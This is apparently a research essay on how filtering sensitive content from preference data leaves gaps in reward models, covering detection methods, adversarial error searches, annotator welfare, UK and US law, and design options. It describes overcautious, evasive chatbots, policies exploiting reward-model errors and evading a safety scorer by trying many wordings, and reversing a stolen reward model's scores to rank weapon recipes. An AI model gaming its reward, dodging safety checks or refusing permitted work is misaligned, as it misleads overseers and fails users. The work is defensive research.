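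At regular intervals, they would measure how many responses contain advice about medicines and how good that advice is. The person or model judging quality must not have the same gap. Bai and colleagues checked for overoptimization by splitting their preference data in half, training a reward model on each half, and scoring a policy trained against one model with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. This test works well for errors that come from the particular pairs in each half, but a deletion affects both halves equally, so both models could overrate the same removed content. Pharmacists or a reward model trained on complete data from another source would be better judges.

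If both policies initially mention medicines in 1% of their responses, 10,000 responses from each would be enough to distinguish 1% from 1.5%. Random variation between training runs is a bigger worry, so each arm would need several runs.

A policy trained with a reward model whose data excluded medical advice can be compared with one whose reward model had the full data. If the first policy writes more about medicines than the second, its reward model probably overrates medical advice. If it writes less, its reward model probably underrates such advice, and users would get vague answers to reasonable questions. If it writes the same amount but gives worse advice, that would suggest its reward model scores medical advice fairly on average but doesn't score good advice above bad. A developer who only counted how often the subject came up would miss this last result.

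## How to find gaps in coverage

Developers can look for gaps without running that experiment. The easiest check requires little more than a log file, but developers need labelled examples of the removed content for the most informative one.

### Keeping a record of deletions

A useful record lists each deletion with its category, the version and threshold of the filter, and whether the prompt or the response triggered it. If an annotator skipped the task, the record should give the reason. Where the law allows, the developer should also keep a random sample of deleted items in restricted storage, because some of the later checks need real examples. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly recommends, for the rest of the reward, documenting rubrics, rules and thresholds and versioning them with the reward model.

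During policy training, the developer can run the same filter on the policy's responses and track the share it flags. Filters make mistakes, so this share needs a correction. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the filter catches 80% of harmful text and also flags 3% of harmless text. If f is the flagged share, the true harmful share is

$$p = \frac{f - 0.03}{0.80 - 0.03}$$

If the flagged share of responses, f, rises from 4.5% to 10.7%, the harmful share has risen from 2% to 10%. A fivefold increase in harmful responses therefore only slightly more than doubles f.

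This check directly measures drift towards a removed region, and it takes little enough compute to run in every round. It can't show whether the drift is bad, since the policy may be giving more good medical advice. It also misses drift towards wording that the filter doesn't catch, because f stays flat. The survey recommends signals that don't depend on the filter, such as responses that score unusually high but do poorly on independent checks, and disagreement between evaluators.

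### Auditing the data that remain

A dataset can also have gaps because nobody collected the missing examples, and a deletion record won't show these. Chehbouni and colleagues found several in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Among the 50 identity terms they counted in the prompts, "old", "young" and "American" were more common in the helpfulness part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness part. They also used an automated method to find topics, and the two parts shared only one, made up of generic words such as "human", "assistant" and "help". The helpfulness topics included cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness topics included digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, so the dataset probably has few ordinary questions about alcohol.

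The researchers also read responses that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful of two. They developed three categories using 400 conversations, then labelled about 4,200, a random tenth of the harmlessness part of the dataset.

| Label | What the preferred response did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm and gave advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Wrote nonsense, repeated the question or failed to understand it | 44.5% |
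| Harmful | Answered the harmful request or expressed harmful opinions about minorities | 43.7% |

Only about 5,000 of the 42,000 pairs (about 12%, with a sampling error of about one percentage point) have a preferred response that a developer would want a chatbot to copy. Judging coverage by the total number of pairs would therefore overestimate it more than eightfold.

In the "harmful" pairs, the preferred response was harmful, but the rejected one was worse. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because the label suggests that annotators picked a good answer. This is a serious problem for a policy that learns to imitate the preferred responses, but less so for a reward model, which also has to rank bad responses.

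An audit can only count what the auditor thought to look for. A list of identity terms won't reveal that a dataset has no questions about painkillers, and an automated topic search finds only topics that are present. The developer needs to compare the dataset with an outside list, such as the subjects that users ask a deployed chatbot about. A missing subject doesn't prove that the scores are wrong, though. The reward model trained only on code, for example, still did well on safety.

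### Measuring distance from the data

Some methods find unfamiliar text without a list of subjects. The developer runs the training data through a language model and records its internal activations for each item. The distance between a new item's activations and the rest then indicates how unusual the item is. The most common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2(x) = (x - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu)$$

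Here x is the new item's activations, μ is the average activations over the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A text that is one unit above average on both has a squared distance of about 1. A text that is one unit above average on the first and one unit below on the second has a squared distance of 20, because that combination is rare even though each value is ordinary.

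Bai and colleagues tested this method in 2022 by computing μ and Σ from helpfulness prompts and checking whether harmlessness prompts were further away. To focus on unusual combinations, they subtracted a second distance that ignores correlations. In the example, this second distance is 2 for both texts, so the texts' final scores are about −1 and 18.

They measured success by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar item scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Without any harmful examples, the best result was about 0.85, from the middle layers of their 52-billion-parameter model. Giving the detector ten harmful prompts raised this to 0.94. With the same number of examples, a model 4,000 times smaller reached 0.86. The improvement from so few examples is a good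 reason to keep at least a few deleted items.

An AUROC of 0.94 still produces many false alarms when the removed content is rare. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar items both follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar items would catch about 71% of unfamiliar ones. Among 100,000 items with 100 from the removed region, it would flag about 71 of those 100 and 4,995 others. The helpfulness and harmlessness prompts also differ in many ways besides harm, so a single deleted topic would probably be harder to detect. The score measures how unusual a prompt is, not whether the reward model scores the responses correctly.

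*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* tested a simpler detector in 2023, which uses only the reward model's scores for a pair of responses and treats low scores as a sign of unfamiliarity. The detector's AUROC was 0.73 for responses translated from English into French, Spanish and German, and 0.63 for prompts translated the same way. A threshold that caught 95% of the translated responses would also have flagged 71% of the ordinary ones. The method is especially unsuitable for finding overrated content, because it treats high scores as a sign of familiarity.

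More recent detectors use the reward model's internal features. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model with a narrow internal layer that discards information irrelevant to the preference labels. They measure the Mahalanobis distance between each new response and the responses of the starting policy, and flag a response if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should exceed its distance. A rising share of flagged responses during training is a warning sign. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model were clear outliers.

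They didn't stand out in a standard reward model, so developers can't simply add this detector to one they already have. Like the novelty penalty of Yu and colleagues, a deletion detector would need to measure distance from the filtered preference data instead of from the policy's responses.

Text can also be close to the average training example and still be hard to score. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) measured how far policies' responses were from the average training example of a group of reward models. Policies trained with a higher β in DPO wrote responses closer to that average, yet the reward models were more uncertain about them. The study suggests this was because the responses were less varied. Content missing from the data could also be close to the average. If a dataset contains recipes and first aid but no advice on doses of medicine, that advice might lie between the two, and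 a single average and covariance can't represent a hole in the middle of the data.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends on differences between paired responses, so a better measure of coverage would use those differences. *RewardUQ* (2026) includes a method of this kind in a comparison of uncertainty estimates. If z is the feature vector of a response, its uncertainty is

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z_c - z_r)(z_c - z_r)^\top$$

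where c and r mark the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. Take the two-feature example with λ at 1 and 10,000 pairs whose responses differ by one unit of detail and never in hazard. A harmless answer with a detail of 2 has an uncertainty of 0.02, while a hazardous answer with the same detail has an uncertainty of 1. The method finds the gap because the base model represents hazard separately. If the base model represented the hazardous answer as merely detailed, both answers would have the same low uncertainty.

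This method ranked highest in most of the study's settings, but an ensemble did better after training on UltraFeedback. Results depended heavily on the starting model, and the methods that leave it unchanged worked better when it was already a reward model. The researchers tested on RewardBench, which doesn't measure how well the estimates work on removed content.

### Searching for wrong scores

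A reward model can score unfamiliar text correctly and still make mistakes on familiar text, so some researchers search for scoring errors directly. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a system that looks for acceptable responses with low scores and unacceptable ones with high scores. It then adds corrected pairs to the training data and retrains the reward model.

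They tested REFORM on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, using variants of the most influential 5% of training pairs. The retrained models were generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelled words, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on HH-RLHF and from 68.75% to 67.01% on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these drops amount to three and nine pairs, so they could be noise. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang describe a later version that adds a larger model, and they report an average improvement in robustness of 35% to 45%.

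*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) introduced Adv-RM, which trains a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. It found errors in three leading reward models, and human judges confirmed 79% to 100% of the sampled cases, depending on the model. One reward model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

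The researchers then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as rejected examples. Policies trained on the new scores stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps, but this took about three times the usual compute. Adding more examples made the results worse, perhaps because they were too similar to one another.

Neither system is designed to find a removed topic. REFORM alters responses to prompts in the dataset, so it never reaches a deleted prompt. Bukharin and colleagues trained their reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference, which excludes unsafe content, and their search probably used few prompts that led to such content. Accuracy on RewardBench's safety section hardly changed, from 85.4% to 85.1%. If the record includes deleted prompts, a developer could start either search from them.

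Like other ensemble methods, Adv-RM can miss errors that its reward models share. It also labels the responses it finds as bad without human review. This was reasonable in a test with simulated preferences, where the responses found by the search were usually worse the more two reward models disagreed about them (a correlation of −0.70). Among ordinary responses, the correlation was only −0.05. A good answer about depression could also cause strong disagreement if neither reward model had trained on the subject, and Adv-RM would then train the next reward model to reject it.

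These searches find wrong scores but don't explain them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method for looking for the reasons. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, the method identified six features that the model might be rewarding by mistake, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Retraining on examples that target such features reduced bias in three reward models and largely preserved their general accuracy. An explanation like "favours prestigious language" lets a developer predict which bad answers on a removed topic, such as medicine, will score well.

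### Testing the removed categories

The most reliable check is to give the reward model labelled pairs from each removed category and count its mistakes. If the true error rate in a category is p, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 random pairs is (1 − p)^300. This chance is about 5% when p is 1%, so if the model makes no mistakes on 300 pairs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate in that category is below about 1%.

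A random sample of all traffic contains too few pairs from rare categories. If a category makes up 0.1% of traffic, a sample of 3,000 pairs contains about three from that category, and getting all three right only shows that the error rate is below 63%. A random sample would need about 300,000 pairs to include 300 from the category, so developers have to sample each category separately (stratified sampling).

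Each category also needs several kinds of pair, because they reveal different errors.

| Better response | Worse response | What a mistake suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Instructions for causing harm | The reward model gives hazard too little weight |
| Supportive answer | Curt refusal | It favours refusals too much |
| Answer with a safe dose | Similar answer with a fatal dose | It lacks the relevant knowledge |
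| Vague, wrong answer | Dangerous, wrong answer | It can't rank bad responses |

Testing ten categories with 300 of each of the four kinds of pair would take 12,000 pairs. Using 100 of each reduces the total to 4,000, and a perfect result on a set of 100 shows that the error rate is below about 3%. Few reward models will get a perfect result, and labels contain mistakes too. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a flawless reward model will appear to make about 15 errors in 300 pairs.

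Even if the reward model has a low error rate on these pairs, training a policy against it can produce responses that exploit rare errors. The developer should therefore also test the reward model on responses from policies that have already trained against it.

Public benchmarks cover only part of this table. *RMGAP* has 1,097 test items, each with four responses in different styles and prompts that each call for a particular style. In one item, about the meaning of armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This weakness mostly concerns style. RMGAP's safety items use only harmless questions that sound dangerous, and they exclude responses containing standard refusal phrases, so always preferring harmful instructions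 to a refusal would not lower a reward model's score. RewardBench's safety section does test that preference, but it has few pairs like those in the last two rows of the table.

Developers therefore have to build much of the test themselves, which means storing and labeling the removed content. A test is much smaller than a training set, though, and the developer never has to publish it. An outside organization could hold the pairs, run the reward model on them and return only the error rate for each category. Pharmacists could label the medical pairs, and people who have agreed to read disturbing text could label the violent ones. Bai and colleagues warned their crowdworkers about upsetting content and often invited them to switch to the helpfulness task.

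Some material, such as sexual content involving children, is illegal for most organizations to possess. A developer can test related text, such as advice on preventing abuse, but should treat the illegal category as untested. For other categories, the developer can easily draw test pairs from the sample of deleted items, but that sample contains only what the filter recognized. The developer should add examples from elsewhere, especially ones in ordinary words that the filter would probably miss.

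## Whether sensitive content belongs in a reward model's training data

A developer who has collected labelled pairs to test a reward model on the removed categories could also train the model on similar pairs. There are good reasons to hesitate, and they vary by category, for example between swearing and instructions for making a weapon.

### Arguments for including it

A reward model has to score sensitive responses whether or not it has trained on any. People ask public chatbots about overdoses and abusive partners, and if a developer leaves out training pairs on these topics, the model's ranking of the answers depends partly on chance.

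Nvidia's reward models did well on safety tests after training on filtered data. Those tests mostly check whether a model prefers refusals, so they are much weaker evidence of how well it scores responses to questions that deserve an answer.

A small number of examples may be enough. Clymer and colleagues changed how reward models generalized by replacing 6 of 650 training examples, and ten harmful prompts greatly improved a detector of unfamiliar text. But small sets can also do damage. Puri and Prakash needed only 1,000 badly labelled pairs to make two finished reward models prefer harmful advice. A developer who adds a few hundred sensitive pairs should therefore spend more time than usual on each label. If three clinicians each spend five minutes on each of 300 medical pairs, the work takes 75 hours, a small amount of time by the standards of AI development.

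The developer can also keep the overseer internal. The chatbot that people use doesn't have to train on the same text, and could start from a base model that knows less about dangerous subjects than the overseer's does. This argument doesn't apply to Nvidia or anyone else who publishes preference data, because they can't control what others train on it. It also depends on nobody outside getting hold of the overseer.

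### Hazardous detail

A generative reward model writes text, so it might reproduce a recipe for a weapon, which a scalar reward model can't do because it outputs only a number. But the scores alone can be dangerous. Suppose a reward model has learned to give its lowest scores to the weapons instructions most likely to work. Someone who stole it could generate 1,000 candidate recipes with another model and keep the one with the lowest score, which is best-of-n with the sign reversed.

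The developer can avoid much of this risk by not teaching the overseer which weapons recipes would work. The overseer should rank a refusal above any weapons recipe, but it doesn't need to rank one recipe above another. If the training pairs never compare two recipes, the scores should carry less information about which would work, although some could still come from the base model. The developer can also replace every score below a certain level with the same low number, which helps as long as a thief gets only the scores and not the model. Neither method works for medicine, because there the overseer has to tell a good detailed answer from a bad one.

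### Harm to annotators

Someone usually has to read sensitive content before a model trains on it. *Locating Risk* (2025) lists burnout, secondary trauma, changes in belief and post-traumatic stress disorder among the documented effects on people who label, moderate or deliberately provoke harmful content. It adds that as software takes over routine labelling, people are increasingly left with the disturbing work.

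Much less is known about how the risk depends on the content. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes psychological research on red-teamers (the people who provoke harmful content) as limited, including research on how risk varies with severity. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or related work. One problem they found was the marginalization of vulnerable red-teamers. More than half of the interviewees had done the work for less than a year, so the interviews can't show much about long-term effects.

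In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 US crowdworkers try to make chatbots misbehave. They warned the workers about sensitive content and let them choose topics within their tolerance. In surveys and informal feedback, the workers reported enjoying the task and feeling no significant negative emotions.

This probably understates the risk, because workers who disliked the task could stop. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Because workers chose their own topics, the dataset will also contain little about subjects that most people would rather not write about.

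Other precautions limit exposure directly. The annotators of toxic memes in *STEMTOX* (2025) received only 50 samples and had a 15-minute well-being session each day. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers with conflict photographers, who also document disturbing material, and argues that organizations can adapt the photographers' protective strategies. These precautions seem sensible, but a daily limit isn't evidence that work within that limit is safe.

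Annotators' exposure to disturbing text grows with the size of the dataset. If three people read each pair and each person reads 50 pairs a day, labelling 1,000 pairs takes 60 person-days and labelling 100,000 takes 6,000. Harm to annotators is therefore a strong argument against collecting disturbing text on a large scale, but a weaker one against a small set that volunteers label with proper support. It hardly applies to milder sensitive content, such as a question about painkillers.

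### Legal limits and privacy

The clearest legal limit concerns child sexual abuse material. In the UK it is a crime to make, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones, according to the UK government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026 (2026). The Serious Crime Act 2015 also covers some text, making it an offence to possess advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, so a preference dataset containing such a response could be illegal to hold.

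Until recently, the law also obstructed testing. Lord Hanson (2025), a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when testing whether an AI could produce this material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers create defences for testers they have authorized. The offences it covers include possessing written guidance on abuse. According to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers will be able to authorize AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. The section protects no one until ministers make regulations and authorize particular testers.

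The power may also cover less than an overseer's developer would want. It defines testing as finding out whether someone could use a technology to create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose. An authorized tester could probably check whether a policy writes such text, but the definition doesn't mention training a reward model on the results. Checking how a reward model scores existing material doesn't clearly fit the definition either, since a reward model doesn't write anything.

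The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing a program for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. This part of the Act had not come into force by July 2026. In its factsheet, the government describes the targets as offenders who optimize models for this purpose, and rules out criminalizing AI developers.

Testers in the United States face similar risks. In Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the legal researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies may sincerely want to improve their models but face legal risk if they try. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but testers there are still subject to stricter federal laws. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. For now, industry guidance such as Tech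 Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* recommends lawful testing that reflects how offenders behave.

These laws rule out training on the illegal material. They don't justify deleting lawful text about the subject, such as advice for a teacher who suspects abuse, though a broad filter would probably delete that too.

The privacy objection is easier to answer. People whose phone numbers appear in someone else's chat log never agreed to let a model train on those numbers. But a model can learn almost as much from invented details, because the right response usually depends on why someone wants the information. For example, a request to find out where an ex-partner now lives is just as troubling when the name is invented.

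### Why harmful examples need benign ones beside them

Harmful examples can also make an overseer too cautious, as the policies that refused a question about yogurt suggest, and this is a good objection to adding harmful examples alone. Suppose a slur appears in every abusive response in the training data and in no other response. The reward model has one weight for the slur and one for abuse, both starting at 0. Because the two features always occur together, each training step changes both weights equally. If people choose the harmless response 98% of the time, the two weights have to add up to about −4, so each ends at about −2.

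Both weights are wrong. A history lesson loses two points for quoting the slur, so it beats an equally good lesson without the quotation only 12% of the time. Abuse in polite words loses two points when it should lose four, so it beats an equally detailed harmless response 12% of the time instead of 2%.

Now suppose the developer adds pairs of history lessons, one with the slur and one without, and people like both equally. The slur's weight moves to 0 and the weight for abuse moves to −4. This fixes both errors, because the reward model no longer penalizes history lessons for containing the slur and penalizes disguised abuse more heavily.

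Existing safety classifiers show signs of relying on vocabulary. Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails with a list of sexual words that ignores context. For two of the three, agreement with the list was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Automated systems also flagged a sentence that human annotators would have kept, about how audiences in the early seventies received a Black woman who sang about sex.

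In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built the necessary contrast into a safety dataset for ten African languages. For each scenario, a language model wrote two safe prompts and two unsafe ones, so the setting stays the same while the intent changes. A reward model would need preferences that favor a refusal on the unsafe prompts and a useful answer over a refusal on the safe ones.

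### AI-written examples

If a model writes the examples, people don't have to compose harmful text, but someone may still have to read it. Azime and colleagues used xAI's Grok 3 to write the scenarios, prompts and responses. Three paid native speakers then labelled each prompt as safe or unsafe, and annotators also checked the translations.

The researchers chose Grok 3 partly because safety mechanisms sometimes stopped other models from writing about sensitive topics. Refusals and quality checks removed only 253 of the 20,000 planned prompts, or 1.3%. But a low average can hide much larger losses on the most sensitive subjects. If a generator refuses 2% of requests for insults and 90% of requests for weapons instructions, 1,000 requests for each would yield 980 insults and 100 sets of instructions. The synthetic dataset would then lack much the same content as a filtered one.

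Model-written examples can also be unrealistic. Azime and colleagues had three native speakers rate each scenario for plausibility and cultural accuracy, which should catch the worst mistakes. It is harder to check whether the prompts resemble what users type. A model asked for an abusive message may write a caricature, and an overseer trained on caricatures could miss ordinary abusive messages.

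Starting from existing examples reduces this problem. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to convert 1,000 cases from public safety datasets into other formats, such as long conversations and logs of AI agents using tools. They then trained a small guardrail on all the versions. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, and its results on ordinary prompts and responses barely changed. This shows that synthetic data can help a guardrail recognize known harms in new formats, but not that it can make up for a subject missing from the training data, because the original cases already covered the harms.

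### Written principles in place of human labels

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot without any human labels for harm. They wrote around ten principles and used them in two stages:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harm. It criticizes each answer according to a principle and rewrites it, and the researchers fine-tune a model on the rewritten answers.
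2. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picks the better answer in each pair according to a principle. These choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, train the reward model.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting chatbot to ones trained on earlier human labels for harm, and it was less evasive. The researchers say their previous chatbots were evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts, so replacing the human labels seems to have improved the data in this respect.

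The method still uses sensitive content. Crowdworkers had written many of the harmful prompts, and the first answers were usually toxic. A company can generate such answers with its own helpful-only model without refusals, but an outside researcher using a commercial chatbot often can't. The main benefit is that people don't have to read and compare the answers, but this doesn't address legal bans on the content or hazardous detail in it.

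The principles and the judge that applies them also limit how good the labels can be. Del Pinal and colleagues' results differed greatly between constitutions. The judges that Alloula and colleagues tested often applied the boundaries they had learned in training, regardless of the prompt.

### Leaving out the dangerous details

A reward model can learn to penalize some kinds of harmful help from examples that contain no accurate harmful information. In an example from *Constitutional AI*, someone asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the harmful answer recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. Ranking a refusal above this answer teaches the reward model to penalize help with hacking without showing it how to hack.

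A developer could also replace the dangerous passage with a label, such as "steps for making a nerve agent". Rathi and Radford hid medical words from a model in pretraining, and it could still learn to refuse health questions, which is mildly encouraging. But the overseer might learn to penalize the label and not the text it replaces. Replacing the passage with invented details would probably transfer better, because they look more like what a policy would write. Neither approach can teach the difference between a safe dose and a fatal one, because the overseer would need to see the real doses.

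### A separate safety scorer

The developer can also confine the sensitive data to a second model, which few people can access and which the developer can retrain separately. One way to combine the two models is

$$r_{\text{total}}(x, y) = \begin{cases} r(x, y) & \text{if } s(x, y) \ge \tau \\ r_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s is the safety score, τ is a threshold and r_min is a fixed low reward. In the two-feature example, with the hazard weight at 0, the harmful answer scores 2 and the refusal 0.5. If the safety scorer catches 90% of harmful answers and r_min is −5, harmful answers score −4.3 on average, far below the refusal. But if the scorer's misses are independent, a policy that tries 16 wordings has an 81% chance of finding at least one that gets through, and that answer still scores 2. The safety scorer therefore needs fresh examples during policy training, just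 as the main reward model does.

Ganguli and colleagues tested a related system that generated 16 responses, ranked them with a harmlessness model and kept the two least harmful. At every model size, it was the hardest of their systems to provoke into harmful responses, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive. A threshold should cause less evasion than a ranking, because extra caution doesn't help a response that already passes. The scorer still needs benign examples, or it will reject good answers.

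### Abstaining and asking a person

An overseer can also decline to score a response and refer it to a person. Pham and colleagues describe guardrails as routers that block a message, let it through or defer the decision. Deferring works only if the guardrail's confidence closely matches its accuracy. Every public guardrail they tested had an average gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on at least one unfamiliar format. With a gap that size, a guardrail that is 95% confident might be right 65% of the time, so it would rarely refer the cases that most need a person's judgment.

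Pham and colleagues' training method reduced the gap by an average of 35 points compared with the guardrail they started from. The method compares the guardrail's confidence about one version of a case with how reliably it labels the other versions. If the guardrail's confidence is 0.95 on an agent log, but it gives the correct label an average probability of only 0.6 on the other versions, training lowers the confidence. The method penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, because underconfidence leads to unnecessary referrals, which a person can correct. The researchers tested unfamiliar formats and policies, but unfamiliar subjects could be harder.

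During policy training, a response without a score still needs a reward. One option is to give it the average score of the other responses to the same prompt, so that training neither encourages nor discourages it. People could review only a fraction of these cases. If a training run produces ten million responses and the overseer refers 1% of them, people would have 100,000 to read, which would take 2,000 working days at the *STEMTOX* limit of 50 a day. The developer could have people label a random sample and retrain the overseer on it, but that would again put some sensitive content in the training data.

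### Five kinds of content

The minimum amount of content needed to teach an overseer varies by class of content. The amounts below are judgements based on the evidence so far, since no experiment has compared them directly.

| Class | What the overseer must decide | Least harmful content needed | Benign examples to add | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity and slurs | Whether the words attack someone | Short abusive messages, some without slurs | Quotations, history, friendly swearing | New slang, and cases that depend on who is speaking |
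| Self-harm and medical advice | Whether the answer is accurate and supportive | Dismissive answers and wrong doses, checked by clinicians | Supportive answers, correct doses | Rare conditions, and facts the base model lacks |
| Personal information | Whether the request could harm the person concerned | Requests to track someone, with invented details | A letter with the user's own address, a shop's phone number | Whether a given detail belongs to a real person |
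| Weapons-related detail | Whether the answer gives usable help | Refusals paired with answers that contain invented details | Chemistry lessons, history, safety advice | Dangerous help in harmless-looking technical language |
| Illegal sexual material | Whether to refuse, and whether related text is lawful | Refusals of briefly described requests, after legal review | Prevention advice, support for survivors, sex education | How the overseer scores the material itself |

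The case for including sensitive content is strongest for self-harm and medical advice. Many questions on these topics deserve a good answer, but filters remove good answers along with bad ones, and the overseer needs real medical facts to tell them apart. The harmful examples can leave out methods of self-harm. A reply that tells a depressed person to cheer up is a useful bad example, and few annotators would find it distressing to read.

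Slurs are harder to replace with invented words because the overseer has to recognize the real ones. But the examples can be short, and public datasets already contain many. For personal information, the developer can invent nearly everything.

For weapons content, the developer deliberately accepts a gap in what the reward model learns. The model learns to rank refusals highest but doesn't learn to compare weapon recipes with each other. It may therefore miss a dangerous answer that looks like ordinary chemistry, so a separate scorer with restricted access is most useful for this topic.

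For illegal sexual material, the developer has to rely on both refusals and lawful text. A reward model trained only on the lawful text might learn that any response on the subject is acceptable, while one trained only on refusals might rank a refusal above advice for a survivor of abuse.
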